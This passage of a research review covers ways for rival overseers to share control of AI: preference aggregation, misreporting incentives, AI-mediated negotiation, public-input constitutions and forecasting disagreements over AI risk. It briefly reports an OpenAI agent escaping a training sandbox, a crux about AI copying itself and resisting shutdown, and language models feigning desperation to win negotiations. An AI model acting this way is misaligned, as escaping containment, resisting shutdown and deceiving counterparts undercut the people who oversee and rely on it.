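Mongin describes a related problem with agreement about probabilities. Two people each draw a ball from an urn, put it back, and don't tell each other the colour. The urn contains very few white balls, so anyone who draws one will think the other person probably didn't. If both draw white balls, both will say that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. An observer who hears both answers can work out that the number is two. Similarly, two overseers might each find a warning sign and assume it is the only one. In Mongin's example, the two people correct themselves once they hear each other's answers.

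In the launch example, a short conversation about reasons would have revealed that the overseers disagreed about almost everything. If they used a system that searched only for plans both would accept, they might never have that conversation. Automated planning could thus stop people from correcting their beliefs, as Critch and Krueger feared.

Critch and Russell avoid part of this problem by assuming that the principals already know each other's beliefs and no longer want to change their own. In practice, this means trying Direction 23 first. Their plan also gives people a reason to start with accurate beliefs, since they lose influence if they predict badly. But the weights depend on the beliefs that people held when they signed, so learning more later doesn't increase their weight. The incentive also fails for predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left to gain influence from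 being right.

### What strategic misreporting does

The assumption that everyone knows everyone else's beliefs also rules out lying. Without it, Alice could claim to have no idea what colour the cake is, which would make her weight 0.5 whatever the robot saw. If the cake was red, Bob's weight would be 0.1 and Alice would get all of it. If it was green, Bob's weight would be 0.9, and the robot would split the cake equally because that scores slightly higher than giving Bob everything. Under her real beliefs, Alice would expect 29 instead of 27. Bob would expect only 18, which is worse than always splitting the cake. He might notice this and demand a larger starting weight, so the lie might not work.

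Critch and Krueger also discuss people who stay silent out of fear. A committee member may worry about upsetting colleagues, being punished for an unusual preference or being exploited for a mistaken belief. One remedy they suggest is to let members confide only in the AI system, if the members trust it to keep what they say private.

Their model for honest disclosure is the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction*, in which people pay for any loss that their participation imposes on others. Suppose launching a system now is worth $5 million to one committee member, while another audit is worth $4 million and $3 million to the other two. The audit wins, $7 million to $5 million. If the first member claims that launching is worth $8 million, the launch wins, but that member must pay $7 million for something worth $5 million and ends up $2 million worse off than if they had told the truth.

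This would be hard to use for sharing control of AI, because members would have to put a price on everything at stake. It is also vulnerable to collusion. If both supporters of the audit claimed it was worth $10 million, either claim alone would be enough to win, so neither member would pay anything.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues looked for a way to encourage honesty without payments in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020). In the version of the game they analysed, several people first do some work themselves. A robot infers from this what they want, then tries to maximise the sum of their utilities. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that someone will sometimes gain by misrepresenting their preferences under any such procedure, unless it lets one person decide, allows only two outcomes, or chooses randomly between rules like these.

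Exaggeration is often easy. Suppose a robot copies the average of what two people demonstrate. One spends 20% of the time on safety tests, and the other wants the robot to spend 60%. The second person can bring the average to 60% by spending 100% of the time on tests. Fickinger and colleagues showed that a computer can efficiently calculate the best misleading demonstration for a widely used family of learning methods. They compare such demonstrations to the extreme messages that pranksters fed Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Tay was making racist comments in less than a day.

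Their solution is to make the demonstrations matter to the people giving them. Someone who spends all day on safety tests just to influence the robot loses a day's useful work. Fickinger and colleagues call a procedure *collegial* if people get enough of their reward from their own actions, and prove that honesty is always the best strategy when those direct rewards matter enough. Smaller direct rewards can also reduce manipulation. In a vote with three people and three options, the share of possible preferences open to manipulation falls from 1/3 to 1/9 if people care equally about the direct reward and the robot's choice. An earlier paper with the same main title, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), points out that direct rewards matter more when people give more demonstrations.

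This approach would be weakest for the overseers of a powerful AI system. A developer could show that it cares about safety more convincingly by accepting an expensive delay than by making a statement. But control of the system could be worth far more than the delay costs, so a developer that doesn't care about safety might accept the delay too.

More recent work has found similar problems with language models. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies people who might misreport their preferences to influence a model's training. It defines a strict standard, under which misreporting never helps, and a looser one, under which it can help only a little. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) found in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* that language models negotiating against GPT-4 could improve their payoffs by 20% by pretending to be desperate.

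### AI mediation of negotiations

The strongest evidence that an AI system can find plans people will accept comes from *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026). In the study, 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a fictional web domain. For some of the pairs that reached a deal, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side confidentially and proposed a new agreement, which replaced the original only if both sides accepted it. Both accepted 87% of the time. The proposals rarely changed the price but added terms that people had almost never thought to include. Participants who had GPT-4.1 as a mediator rated their satisfaction with the final deal 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who did not.

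The timing makes it safer for people to be honest. A buyer who urgently needs the domain will hide this while negotiating the price, because the seller could demand more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can reveal the deadline without risking the original deal. Howard Raiffa proposed this approach in 1985, but earlier software had much less success with it. In one study of such software, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved on it. The software used preferences people had stated before negotiating and required them to start talking to each other again.

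The parties still have some reason to mislead the mediator, since someone who pretends to need a concession might get a larger share of the new gains. Acceptance also doesn't prove that both sides gained, because people may have trusted the mediator too readily. Some of the extra satisfaction may also have come from being interviewed.

This procedure could suit overseers better than the Habermas Machine, because it gives them an agreement to fall back on. Rival developers could first sign a simple agreement, such as equal votes, then let a mediator suggest improvements that either could reject. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) instead describes an AI system that interviews people before they meet, to help them prepare. Its two studies compare the system with a human mediator in a conflict between roommates.

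AI systems can also mediate during an argument. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey. Some disputes had a mediator based on GPT-5, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had none. The AI mediator reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human mediators did, and suggested more trade-offs. The study found only marginal evidence that it was better at helping the parties find mutual gains.

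The mediators could see how each party had divided 100 points between the refund, the reviews and the apologies. Sellers' answers before and after the dispute correlated at only 0.58 on average, so a plan based on their first answers could soon be out of date. Their bonuses also depended on achieving the goals they had called important, so they may have been tempted to give more points to whatever seemed easiest to win.

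### Whether later systems handle differing beliefs

The buyer in Hale and Gratch's dispute claims to have received the wrong jersey, while the seller claims the buyer misread the listing. This is a disagreement about a fact, but the 100 points record only what each side wants. Most of the later work also leaves out differences in belief. Desai and colleagues' agent explicitly represents each principal's beliefs, but it came two years before ARCHES. Fickinger and colleagues' games include only differing preferences. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) cites Desai and colleagues but deals with people who value the future differently.

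*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer, describing a single assistant that serves several users with different goals, roles and private information. Private information can lead people to different beliefs, but tracking who knows what is different from planning for people who would still disagree after sharing that information. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, study agents that serve only one principal. Their 75-item benchmark tests whether an agent stays loyal while another party pressures it for information or concessions. Rivals might use such agents to negotiate over a shared system, but the agents wouldn't provide a shared plan by themselves.

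Yang and Nyarko's mediator does the task of Direction 24 best, because people with different interests accepted its plans. Its interviews could also have revealed different beliefs, but the experiment did not test this. The participants had no powerful system to share and no rival project to return to. Critch and Russell wrote with rival nations in mind, but their method has been tried only with simulated principals. Neither experiment measured whether people held more accurate beliefs or took fewer dangerous risks. Desai and colleagues' estimates of the loser's expectations come closest to measuring whether cooperation would last.

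Researchers could combine these approaches in a mediator that asks overseers what they expect to happen as well as what they want, then proposes terms that depend on later test results. It could reject any proposal if no single belief would justify it to everyone. But to prevent the launch that both overseers rated at 0.9%, the mediator would also have to get them to compare their reasons, including some they might have told it only because the conversation was confidential.

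## Public deliberation used to write rules for AI models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand members of the public how their models should behave, and used the answers to write rules. This is the closest thing in practice to multi/single delegation, because many people's views become instructions for one AI system. The companies chose whom to ask, what to ask and which answers to use.

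### The collective constitution of 2023

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a *constitution*, a list of written principles. The company had compiled the list it used in 2023 itself, drawing on documents such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That year Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) trained an experimental model on principles from the public instead. CIP had already been running "Alignment Assemblies", which its *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* describes as a way to find out how society's input can shape AI.

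*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and geography. The company could not balance the sample by race. The researchers screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data.

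Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reports that participants saw the invitation "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They responded on Polis, an open-source platform that governments have also used to gather opinions on policy. People on Polis submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's, but don't discuss them.

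The researchers started with 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. One proposal they dismissed as irrelevant was that the AI should report illegal activity, which a chatbot could not do. Many of today's AI agents can send messages, so the same proposal would now deserve a vote.

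### From votes to principles

Polis uses voting patterns to sort participants into groups with similar opinions. It found two groups here, one nearly twice the size of the other. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by multiplying the probabilities that a random member of each group would agree with it:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller group support a statement, the statement scores 0.57. If 86% of each group support another, it scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would have made it into the constitution, even though about 83% of all participants would have supported the first.

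*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. This slightly understates the agreement required, since a statement could pass only if at least 72% of each group agreed, but it reasonably describes how the process treats minorities within the groups. If 10% of each group objects to a statement, it scores 0.81 and passes easily, however strongly they object.

The cut-off depended mainly on the length of Anthropic's constitution rather than on public opinion. The constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted a similar length because they were not changing the training method. They then merged overlapping statements by hand and reworded each one as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

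Participants did not vote on the finished text. They could not say which principles mattered most or what the model should do when two conflicted, which left the trade-offs to the model. The finished text omitted statements that divided the two groups, so the model's other training determined how it handled those subjects. Overseers of a powerful system would probably need instructions on those subjects.

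### The public model and the standard model

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a language model compares pairs of the model's answers and picks the one that better follows one of the principles. Training then makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on the standard one, keeping everything else the same.

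The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, while the standard version focused more on what to avoid.

The two models were about equally capable. The public model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the standard model. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The harmlessness ratings differed by 22 Elo points, equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons, but the paper is inconsistent about which model rated higher.

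When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. On questions of political opinion, however, the public model seemed to decline more often. Its answers matched Americans' views two to three percentage points less closely than the standard model's did, for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public's principles about impartiality.

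These differences fit the two constitutions, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model followed its principles. A later paper on the method, *C3AI* (2025), found that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any particular principle. Huang and colleagues also trained only one model per constitution, so it is hard to know how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

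The approach had a small direct effect on Anthropic's products, though Anthropic kept control of Claude's constitution. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, the company said it had added a principle from this research to the constitution, about respect for disability rights.

### OpenAI's grants and its survey of 2025

In 2023, OpenAI's programme "Democratic Inputs to AI" awarded ten grants of $100,000 to outside teams that designed ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. OpenAI later ran its own pilot studies, in which around 1,000 people reviewed both model behaviour and proposed rules.

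OpenAI reported a larger effort in *Collective alignment* (August 2025). It surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI meant the survey to improve the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

Participants each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings. They did not have to read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time. The biggest disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

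The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the rules leave a lot open to interpretation, and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the text of the Model Spec.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes to the rules and tested whether they would bring its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. Staff then reviewed the proposals but did not ask participants whether the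 final versions reflected what they had meant.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or demographic group. The new rule allows political content about any politician, party or campaign if it is for a broad audience. The change clarifies that "general" refers to the audience, not the topic.

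OpenAI turned down a more consequential request from many participants, who wanted models to write political content tailored to particular audiences. The company thought the risk of large-scale individual targeting was too great. According to one of its help pages, OpenAI forbids campaigns to use its tools for individualised messages, even if a person reviews them before they go out. A large share of participants also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already intended to allow this, but postponed it until it had better safeguards.

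OpenAI's refusal on political targeting was probably wise. Participants considered each prompt in isolation, and a single tailored leaflet looks harmless. The danger comes from millions of them, which the survey gave people no reason to consider. But OpenAI could have explained that danger to participants and asked them again instead of deciding for them.

### Public input in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI researchers released more of the survey's data in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which contains around 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts. Participants wrote some of the criteria and only rated others. The ratings, which run from −10 to 10, let readers see why people preferred an answer as well as which one they chose.

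One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under one criterion, the model should leave out moral and religious commentary, and under another, it should explain the Islamic context. The researchers also made a shorter version of the dataset with up to four compatible criteria per prompt, and it includes neither of these. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants, and say that none of the criteria represent OpenAI's position.

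They then asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. The answer that met more of the public's criteria won a little over 60% of comparisons by individual participants. The criteria predicted the crowd's average ranking better, getting about three-quarters of the pairs right.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* provides another large dataset, with 233,319 comparisons of AI answers made by people in five countries. It is hosted on Facebook's account on a data-sharing site. Developers can use such data to train models on more varied preferences, but the participants chose between answers and did not write rules.

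OpenAI still treats the public as a source of feedback. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and representatives of several departments approve the final version. The company says public feedback has led to many changes.

### Choosing several statements instead of one

The 2023 constitution kept only what both opinion groups supported. *Generative social choice* uses several statements, rather than a single group statement, to represent people who disagree. A language model writes new statements, and an algorithm picks a set, called a *slate*, that represents groups in proportion to their size. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) developed the method in *Generative Social Choice*, partly with one of OpenAI's grants.

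The algorithm uses a language model to predict how highly a given person would rate a given statement, and to write statements that a group of a given size would rate highly. If n people need a slate of k statements, each statement should represent n/k people. At each step, the algorithm uses the model to write the statement that some n/k of the remaining people would all rate as highly as possible. It adds this statement to the slate, sets aside the n/k people who like it most, and repeats with the people who remain.

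Fish and colleagues prove that the slate then has a property called *balanced justified representation*, provided that the language model does both tasks perfectly. Write uᵢ(α) for person i's rating of statement α. It must be possible to match every person i to a statement ω(i) on the slate, with n/k people per statement (give or take rounding), so that there is no group S, statement α and rating θ for which

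- |S| ≥ n/k
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S

If a group is large enough to deserve a statement, no other statement that its members could agree on would be better for all of them than the ones they were assigned. This applies to every possible statement, including ones nobody has thought of.

For example, suppose nine people want three statements about how a chatbot should answer political questions. They fall into three groups of three, and everyone in a group gives the same ratings on a scale from 0 to 6:

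| Statement | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present both sides, with sources | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Present both sides, briefly | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Give a direct answer | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Each statement has to represent three people. The algorithm first picks "both sides, with sources", because the three people in group A rate it 6. It then sets group A aside and picks "both sides, briefly", which group B rates 5. Group C gets the last statement, "give a direct answer". Two of the three statements call for both sides, which is what two-thirds of the people want.

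A slate with three statements in favour of presenting both sides would violate the guarantee, because everyone in group C would rather have a direct answer. So would a slate with one such statement and two in favour of direct answers, because only three people want direct answers. At least three others would then have to accept a statement they rate 1, even though they all rate "both sides, with sources" at 4 or higher.

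The guarantee has two gaps that would matter to a small committee. It doesn't cover groups smaller than n/k, so two people who wanted direct answers would have no claim to a statement. It also doesn't protect each individual, because it is met for a large enough group once one member gets a statement that they rate at θ or above, even if the others dislike theirs.

### Results with real and simulated ratings

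In their first pilot, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. The five resulting statements expressed concerns about privacy, user control and truthfulness. Another 100 people then judged the statements, and 93 said that one captured their opinion "mostly" or "perfectly".

In August 2024 the researchers ran a harder test, on abortion. They generated a slate of five statements from 100 people's views and showed it to 100 others. Three statements were clearly pro-choice, one was clearly pro-life, and the fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for legal access in cases of special hardship. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement, and 84 of the 100 said the statement they were matched to captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

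A much simpler method did nearly as well. Fish and colleagues also gave GPT-4o everyone's written answers and asked it to produce five statements directly, and 78 people gave its slate one of the top two ratings. But the algorithm's slate looked more proportional. The researchers searched each slate for groups whose members would all have been better off with a statement from the other slate. The largest such group had 5 members for the algorithm's slate and 9 for GPT-4o's. A group needed 20 members to break the guarantee, so the researchers found no violation in either slate.

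Language models do not predict ratings perfectly, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to these pilots. In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) calculated how much the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. If predicted ratings can be wrong by one level, and the model's statements win only 80% as many supporters as the best possible ones, a group that would have needed 20 members needs 25, and it is protected only from statements more than two levels worse than the one it could have had. The researchers prove that no algorithm could do much better with a model that makes these errors.

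They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. If nine people hold one opinion and a tenth disagrees, giving each opinion one sentence would make the split look even. Under the new rule, the majority's view gets nine-tenths of the words. The new method did better than four alternatives on three sets of drug reviews and a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. However, a language model supplied the ratings, so the tests don't show whether real people would feel better represented.

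A proportional slate can contain statements that contradict each other, which is fine for a report on public opinion. It could also work for a chatbot, which can behave differently for different users. OpenAI has suggested that it might one day offer several sets of defaults. But a committee must either launch a powerful system or not. A slate could show overseers where they disagree before they decide, but it wouldn't give the system an instruction.

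### Influence without control

The 2023 constitution and OpenAI's survey address part of Direction 24, since they produced common rules for people with different values. They do less for the other two directions. Neither tries to settle disagreements about facts or predicts how discussion would change people's minds, since the participants had no discussion.

They clearly fail the second test, because the participants, unlike overseers, helped instruct the system but had no control over it. They could not veto a rule, inspect the model before its release or switch it off. They could stop using it, but they had no rival project to return to, and the company did not need their consent to continue. Their agreement is therefore little evidence about whether rival developers could share a system.

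The companies also decide what the rules are for. One goal of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm, and outsiders with a real share of control might want to renegotiate that goal. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt a public proposal the higher it would rank among the company's rules, so the public has the least influence over the rules that users and developers cannot override.

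Neither project measured whether people reached more accurate beliefs, kept cooperating or took fewer risks, as the third test requires. The clearest example of restraint, OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content, went against what many participants wanted, so consulting more people does not necessarily make a system more cautious.

This work still probably helps prepare for shared oversight. Critch argued that published methods make it harder for companies to dismiss a demand as impossible. Anthropic's experiment, for example, makes it harder for a company to claim that the public can't write usable rules, because it showed that a company could train a model on the public's principles with almost no loss of ability.

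Public input may also make people more willing to accept rules they dislike. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people who disagree about principles may still accept the outcome of a fair procedure. If they do, outsiders have less reason to fight over control of the system, which was one of Critch's concerns. The researchers' practical experience is also useful, because overseers would have to make the same decisions with more at stake, including where to set the cut-off, how to merge similar statements and who should interpret vague answers.

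But a company can gain legitimacy from a consultation without giving up any power. Huang and colleagues warn that their work could distract from the need for public input into how AI companies are run, or make people think their method meets that need. OpenAI also acknowledges that a process with many automated steps may not be legitimate enough.

As a safeguard, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants also vote on statements written by other participants before anyone adopts a slate. The slate would fail if a large enough group all preferred one of those statements to their assigned ones. Companies could use a similar check on proposed rules for their models. Sizeable minorities could then block a rule, but they still could not stop the system.

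## Disagreements about AI risk among experts and between AI developers

In the ARCHES scenario for Direction 23, two AI developers each believe that their own approach is safer and more likely to succeed, and a third party that both trust helps them resolve the disagreement. Parts of this scenario have since happened separately. In 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better predictions, ran moderated discussions between people who disagreed about whether AI might destroy humanity, but the participants were not negotiating control of an AI system. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which control such systems, argued in public about how to limit them, apparently without a moderator.

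### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. The organisers then mixed the two groups, and in the last stage each team read another team's reasoning. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded accurate predictions and written arguments that made other people's predictions more accurate.

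Participants can't be rewarded after an extinction for having predicted it, so on questions like this the organisers rewarded them for predicting what other participants would say, a method called *reciprocal scoring*. This works if careful people tend to converge on the truth. But someone can predict other participants' opinions very well without knowing anything about the risk.

The AI experts and the superforecasters did not converge. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that, in the final forecasts, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at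 prediction. Both groups had cash prizes as an incentive.

The tournament covered many dangers, so participants may have spent too little time on AI to learn why they disagreed. The institute's next project tested this possibility.

### Eight weeks on AI alone

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to investigate their disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the eleven "concerned" participants were all experts in the field, whom the institute found through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The institute chose all 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, so their estimates are weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

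Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. These were their median estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

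The ratio of the concerned group's estimate to the sceptics' fell from 250 to about 170, and many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the arguments they had heard. Ideal reasoners who started from the same beliefs could not remain this far apart once they knew each other's estimates.

The institute found moderate evidence against the simplest explanations for the participants' disagreement. The participants were well qualified and spent the necessary time, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

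### The questions behind the disagreement

The participants' main job was to find *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. They looked for ones that would have an answer by 2030.

Resolving even a good crux can widen the gap between people's risk estimates in percentage points. For example, suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 20% and sees a 50% chance that evaluators will find a certain dangerous ability in AI by 2030. The participant would move to 25% if they found it and 15% if they didn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and the chance of such a finding at 10%, and would move to 0.55% if they found it and 0.05% if they didn't. If the evaluators find nothing, the gap shrinks from about 20 percentage points to 15. If they find the ability, the gap grows to more than 24 points, even though the sceptic's estimate has risen more than fivefold.

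One of the strongest cruxes in the study was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding being shut down. The participants' answers implied that learning the result would narrow the gap by only about 5%, or roughly one percentage point. Most of the disagreement did not depend on anything they expected to observe by 2030.

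The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. An investigation that persuaded one group might therefore not persuade the other. Progress in many AI abilities, though often debated, was not a strong crux for either group.

The sceptics and the concerned group agreed more about the distant future. Both thought that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. But the sceptics' median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

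Some of the disagreement was about broader questions than AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often been fatal for other species. Sharing facts can hardly settle which starting point is better.

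Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle about the limits of adversarial collaboration. I think the study was a partial success by the standard of Direction 23, because the participants learned what their disagreement depended on, even though it barely shrank. The Habermas Machine's participants learned less about what theirs depended on.

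People moderated both projects, and I know of no study from 2025 or 2026 that used an AI system to moderate experts' disagreements about AI risk. I'm not sure an AI moderator would have done better. A mediator like the Habermas Machine is good at stating people's views clearly, but these participants already understood each other. AI might be more useful for finding cruxes. A language model could propose thousands of candidate questions and pick out the few most likely to matter to both sides, which is slow work for 22 people.

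### How the forecasts have done so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
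| Score reached on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Under Critch and Russell's rule for shared AI systems, in which each principal's weight grows with the accuracy of their predictions, these four results would multiply the experts' weight relative to the superforecasters' by about 65. That figure treats the results as independent, but the same advances in AI contributed to all four. It also leaves out the other 34 questions. Across all 38, the two groups did about equally well, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Two overseers who agreed to give the better forecaster more weight would still have to agree on which forecasts to count.

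The institute also found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the scores don't show which side is right about extinction. They are also unlikely to change many minds if the participants in the 2023 project were right that progress in AI abilities was a weak crux.

Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour might have more effect, since the sceptics said they would take those seriously. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped from a training sandbox meant to contain it, and that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. One escape is different from an evaluator's finding that AI can copy itself and resist shutdown, but it would be worth asking the same 22 people for their estimates again.

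### OpenAI proposes a limit, and Anthropic replies

The developers agreed on a good deal at the start of their dispute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies must slow down so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The essay appeared in September, the same month that leading companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that month that OpenAI had been in contact with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

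In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits that the whole industry could share, with *perplexity* as a common measure, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the text has N pieces, and the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the pieces that actually came next, then

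loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better. Companies measure it after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing them well.

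On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed in the company's post *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Passing each limit would require proof of adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. As Constantin points out, the post does not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

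Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed Pachocki's data, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures. But he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

### What they disagree about

Part of this is a *belief disagreement* about how well loss tracks what a model can do. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure.

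Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, makes the same objection and adds that the numbers are hard to compare between companies. One reason is that models divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models assign a passage the same probability, with a natural logarithm of −200, but one splits the passage into 100 pieces and the other into 80. The first has a loss of 2 and a perplexity of about 7.4, and the second has a loss of 2.5 and a perplexity of about 12.2. Companies could fix this problem by measuring loss per character, but their training data and methods also differ.

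Outsiders can investigate some of this without access to the companies. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured how fast reasoning models that anyone can download had improved at a constant level of perplexity. They improved about 52% as fast as the best such models did overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). On these figures, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result will apply directly to the leading companies, especially since a cap would push them to put more effort into everything else.

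Direction 23 is supposed to work this way, by turning a vague dispute into a question that someone can measure. One person did it here with public data and no mediator. The answer partly supports both companies, because a cap would slow AI progress considerably but leave much of it unaffected.

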